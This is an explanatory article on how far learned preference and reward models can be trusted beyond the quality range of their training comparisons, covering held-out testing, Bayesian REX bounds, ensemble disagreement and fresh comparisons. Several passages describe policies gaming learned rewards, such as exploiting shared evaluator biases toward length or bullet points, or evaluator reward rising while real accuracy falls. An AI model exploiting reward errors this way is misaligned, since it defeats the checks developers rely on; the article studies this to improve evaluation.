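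One of their tests more closely resembles scoring a policy as it improves. They trained both kinds of preference model on UltraFeedback, then kept its prompts and replaced the answers with new ones from Llama 3 8B, before and after its own preference training. DPO's scores were again less accurate. But UltraFeedback already contains answers from GPT-4, so the new answers probably didn't exceed the quality range of the training comparisons either.

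Training on DPO's weaker scores also led to smaller gains. Lin and colleagues had a 2B model write new answers, ranked them with either the separate preference model or DPO's scores, and trained the 2B model on the ranked answers. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate model and to 11.1% with DPO's scores. A model trained with DPO can therefore write better answers even when a separate model is better at ranking them.

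### What the students could already do

The argument that comparisons only pick out what pretraining has already supplied is especially strong here, because the students started out stronger than their teachers. The Tülu student had already been trained to imitate answers written by people and by GPT-4o. In some of Geng and colleagues' pairs, the 3B model explains its reasoning while the 1.5B model gives only the answer. A student that already reasons better than either model could improve by explaining its reasoning more often, without learning any new mathematics from the pairs.

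Lee and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had a 4B model solve problems several times and made four kinds of pairs from its solutions: right preferred to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right. The 8B student started at about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks and ended between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever kind it was trained on. If the pairs had mainly taught it which answers are correct, training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones should have lowered its score. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Training on almost any such pairs may instead bring out an ability the student already had. The gains are too small to decide between the two explanations.

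Preference models ranked unfamiliar answers better when they were anchored, that is, kept close to what they had learned in pretraining. This is further evidence that pretraining contributes a good deal. Very strong anchoring worked less well, so the comparisons evidently helped too.

A cleaner test would use a skill that the student lacked before training. None of these studies includes such a test, and none reports how often the student already gave equally good answers before training. Geng and colleagues hope that comparisons between human-level answers might one day help train models that surpass people. If pretraining supplied most of the ability in their experiments, that would be much harder, because a model that surpasses people has fewer examples to draw on.

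## Tests that can support trust above the compared range

Developers can't test a preference model on behaviours that no policy has produced yet, but they can hold back the best behaviours they have for testing, look for disagreement among several preference models, or collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Each of these tests can catch some kinds of error but misses others.

### Holding back the best behaviours

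The simplest test imitates the intended use. Developers sort the compared behaviours by quality, train a preference model on comparisons among the worst ones, and check whether it ranks the best ones correctly. For example, with 12 demonstrations of an Atari game, they could train on the worst eight and test on the six pairs among the best four.

Chemists test models of molecules in much the same way. *BOOM* (2025) covers ten molecular properties and, for each one, leaves the molecules with the rarest values out of training. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) restricts training to materials within a band of formation energies, which indicate how stable a material is, and tests on materials outside the band. One model explained 97.5% of the variation among those outside materials, while a standard neural network's predictions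 stayed close to the training range.

A preference model with the second fault, whose scores level off near the top of the range, would still rank excellent answers above bad ones. It would fail only at ranking excellent answers against each other. Both answers in each test pair should therefore come from the held-back band.

Developers can also use such a band to choose between models. *Structural Regularization* (2020) splits the data into six slices and always validates on the one furthest in the direction of the intended extrapolation. Xiong, Cui and colleagues also use a forward method of this kind in *Evaluating explorative prediction power of machine learning algorithms for materials discovery*. But a developer who picks the best of many models by their results on the top band needs another band for an unbiased test, because the chosen model may have scored well by luck.

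Passing a test supports trust in the next band only if the same features still indicate quality there. A model that had learned from the worst eight Pong demonstrations to reward long games would probably have ranked the best four correctly, but it would still have been wrong about victories. Similarly, a model trained on the delivery robot's runs at up to 0.5 m/s could pass a test at up to 1 m/s, just before the reward peaks. Failing is more conclusive, because a model that cannot rank the band just above its training data is unlikely to do better further up.

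### Sampling many rewards with Bayesian REX

Developers can only test on a held-back band if somebody has judged the behaviours in it. For a new policy that nobody has judged, they can instead fit many reward functions to the same comparisons and check whether these give it similar scores. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, do this with Bayesian REX, a version of T-REX that samples thousands of reward functions instead of learning one.

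The researchers first train a network to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, using the rankings and tasks such as predicting the next screen or working out which action the player took. They then freeze the network and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these 64 features. They sample sets of weights at random, with a higher probability for sets that better explain the rankings under the Bradley–Terry formula. This requires only each game's feature totals, so drawing 100,000 sets takes about five minutes on a laptop.

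To assess a policy, the researchers run it 100 times, average its feature totals and calculate its return under every sampled reward. They use the 5th percentile of these returns as a lower bound, which the policy's return exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. The 95% figure accounts for uncertainty about the weights, but not for a missing feature or an incorrect choice formula. The table compares policies partly trained on the true score with policies that do nothing and one trained on the most probable reward.

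| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
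| Seaquest, doing nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps and collects a small predicted reward at many of them. This looked like the better policy when judged by the mean total predicted reward, but the 5th percentile showed that it wasn't.

In Breakout, the same caution penalized the best policy. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting the upper bricks was good. The researchers added one run from the best policy at the top of the ranking and one run of doing nothing at the bottom. The best policy's lower bound rose to 289.1, and the bound for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

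The Seaquest result is more worrying, because doing nothing had by far the highest lower bound. Nearly all the sampled rewards wrongly scored it highly. Adding one ranked run of doing nothing corrected the error, but someone had to think of including it.

The lower bound also failed for a policy trained on a learned reward. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, this policy had a bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135.

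An alternative that needs fewer resources is to train a few networks separately and compare them. When Brown and colleagues tried this with five T-REX networks on Beam Rider, the best of four partly trained policies got the lowest bound.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 preference models for each task and model size, fine-tuning five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so comparing only such models would understate the uncertainty.

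Averaging five preference models made optimisation safer, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but it did not remove errors that all five shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and chatbots trained for helpfulness still overused stock formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose five models all give an answer 7 points. The answer may be worth 7, or it may be worth 4 and every model scored it 3 points too high. The scores are the same either way, so you can't use them, or anything calculated from them, to tell the two cases apart.

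They also limit the damage that such errors can do. If the errors of $J$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, picking the top-scoring of $K$ answers overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. With $\sigma = 1$ for each model and 1,000 answers, this limit is 3.7 points for one model and 1.2 for the average score of ten models with independent errors. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.21, the limit for ten models is 2.0, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.7.

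A correlation of 0.21 is realistic, at least for right-or-wrong verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among ten language-model judges on preference pairs and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In another panel (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

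Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of preference models grows, the policy optimised against their average reward approaches the policy that optimising their expected reward would produce. This is the best policy only if the models' errors average out to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising while the policy's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell, so the evaluators' errors evidently did not average out to zero.

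Disagreement between models is still a useful warning of error. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies language models that simulate people's answers to questions. When these simulators estimated a difference between two groups, they disagreed more about an invalid estimate than about a valid one 87% of the time. Their disagreement was a much poorer guide to errors in absolute levels. That is encouraging for preference models, which estimate differences, but 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the simulators, and disagreement can't reveal errors that every model shares.

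### What sixty new comparisons establish

New comparisons among the better behaviours can expose a shared error, provided that the people judging them don't share it too. Suppose a preference model agrees with a trusted judgement on all 60 pairs tested. If its error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be only $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%, so developers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. In general, $n$ comparisons without an error give an upper limit on the error rate of about $3/n$, so a limit of 1% takes 300 comparisons and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. If the model makes one error, a limit of 5% takes 93 comparisons.

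This arithmetic assumes that the judgements are correct and the pairs are independent. Raters who misjudge 10% of pairs would contradict even a perfect model about six times in 60. If the 60 pairs are all answers to the same five prompts, they mostly test the model on those five prompts.

The limit applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets an extremely high score. Sixty random pairs contain 120 answers, so the sample has an 89% chance of including no such answer. But a policy that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the top-scoring one will choose a bad answer 63% of the time.

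Developers have to sample the behaviour an optimiser selects to learn about it. They could, for example, compare the trained policy's answers with its predecessor's on 60 new prompts. The result would apply only to that policy on prompts of that kind, and only until training continued. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a fine-tuned Thinking judge reached a higher peak gold rating than one trained with the same judge without fine-tuning. By step 460 its rating was 501, against 542 for the other policy, so a test at the peak would have favoured the wrong judge for a run of that length.

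### Which new pairs to collect

Random pairs are best for estimating an error rate, but other pairs may teach a preference model more. Results have been mixed for choosing pairs on which several models disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which this did no better than choosing at random. In the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, choosing single pairs by how much information they were expected to provide gave lower average returns than ordinary preference learning in four of six tasks. They got better results by placing each new run in a complete ranking.

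Developers also have to choose between pairs with a wide gap in quality and pairs that link many behaviours together. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* works out this trade-off for comparisons between the best of $N$ answers and another answer drawn separately. Let $F(A)$ be the share of sampled answers that are no better than $A$. If each individual answer is rare, unlimited training data of this kind lead to a difference in score of about

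$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(A)}{F(B)}.$$

The difference between answers at the 80th and 40th percentiles is 0.7 points when $N = 2$ and 10.4 when $N = 16$. A larger difference is easier to learn from few comparisons, but a larger $N$ also weakens the links among the other answers.

In the paper's simulations, a large $N$ was better when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ were as good as 8,192 with $N = 2$, but required generating twice as many answers. On these prompts, a small $N$ caught up with a large one as the number of comparisons grew, but never did better.

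The formula also shows why excellent answers are hard to separate. Answers at the 99.9th and 99th percentiles differ by only 0.14 points even when $N = 16$, because so few sampled answers lie between them. Sampling from a better policy would help by supplying more answers in that region. In the paper's safety experiment, adding low-scoring answers to the sample made the preference model better at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, which supports the same principle at the low end of the scale.

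To extend a preference model to behaviours better than those in its training comparisons, developers need to compare the new behaviours with one another and with the best of the old ones. Pairing each excellent answer with a terrible one makes judging easy but doesn't show how the excellent answers rank against one another.

### Extending the range in small steps

Developers can also extend the compared range gradually, by refitting the preference model on fresh comparisons each time the policy improves a little. Each extrapolation is then short, but the risks add up. If each of ten steps is right with an independent probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If the steps are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. To keep the total risk below 5% whether or not the steps are independent, the risk at each step must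 be below 0.5%.

Checks that use evidence independent of the earlier steps stop errors from accumulating, provided developers undo the steps that fail. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and developers redo whatever it catches. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls to about 0.5%, and all ten steps are right about 95% of the time. The check can't catch an error that its own labels also contain, for instance if the previous preference model supplies those labels or if the raters miss the same kind of bug every time.

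Each check also has to use answers that the policy produces after its latest update. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search's history so far. If the models overrate bullet points and the policy has learned to exploit this, its next answers will tend to be overrated, and the condition fails.

Changes that each look like an improvement can add up to a decline. Suppose raters slightly prefer each new version of a chatbot to the last, and each version's answers are 10% longer. After ten new versions, the answers are 2.6 times as long as the original's, and the same raters might prefer the original. Comparing the tenth new version directly with the original would show whether they do.

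### When nobody can judge the better behaviour

If nobody can tell which of two behaviours is better, developers can sometimes measure outcomes, such as whether patients recover or a program keeps running. Outcomes can reveal flaws that raters cannot see, but only if those flaws affect the measurement before a decision is due. Outcomes are also noisy, so a trial needs about 9,800 patients under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 52%. If developers train on the outcome, it becomes another score that a policy can exploit.

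Tasks with an answer key allow a direct check of the judge as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the policy's actual accuracy by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. Trusting the same judge on essays requires assuming that its errors there are similar, which no answer key can test. Tasks with an answer key also provide little information when they are too easy or too hard. In 57% of the groups in the same study, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong.

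Substitutes for an answer key seem least reliable on open-ended prompts, where developers most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two preference models that could each serve as an outside standard of quality. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers also tried to certify how much quality a search could lose. Even with an answer key for the mathematics problems, the result from 80 pairs of answers was uninformative, and they estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs.

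Another option is to run a trial on tasks that experts can judge. Like Le and colleagues, developers would train a preference model on a weaker judge's labels, then use the experts' judgements to measure how much accuracy was lost. The result applies to tasks that experts can't judge only if the weaker judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on those tasks.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models share. For example, if two models both accept a statement and its denial, they must share at least one error. The count gives a minimum for shared error but no maximum, because consistent errors produce no contradictions. A group of preference models that overrates every long answer by the same amount would pass this check.
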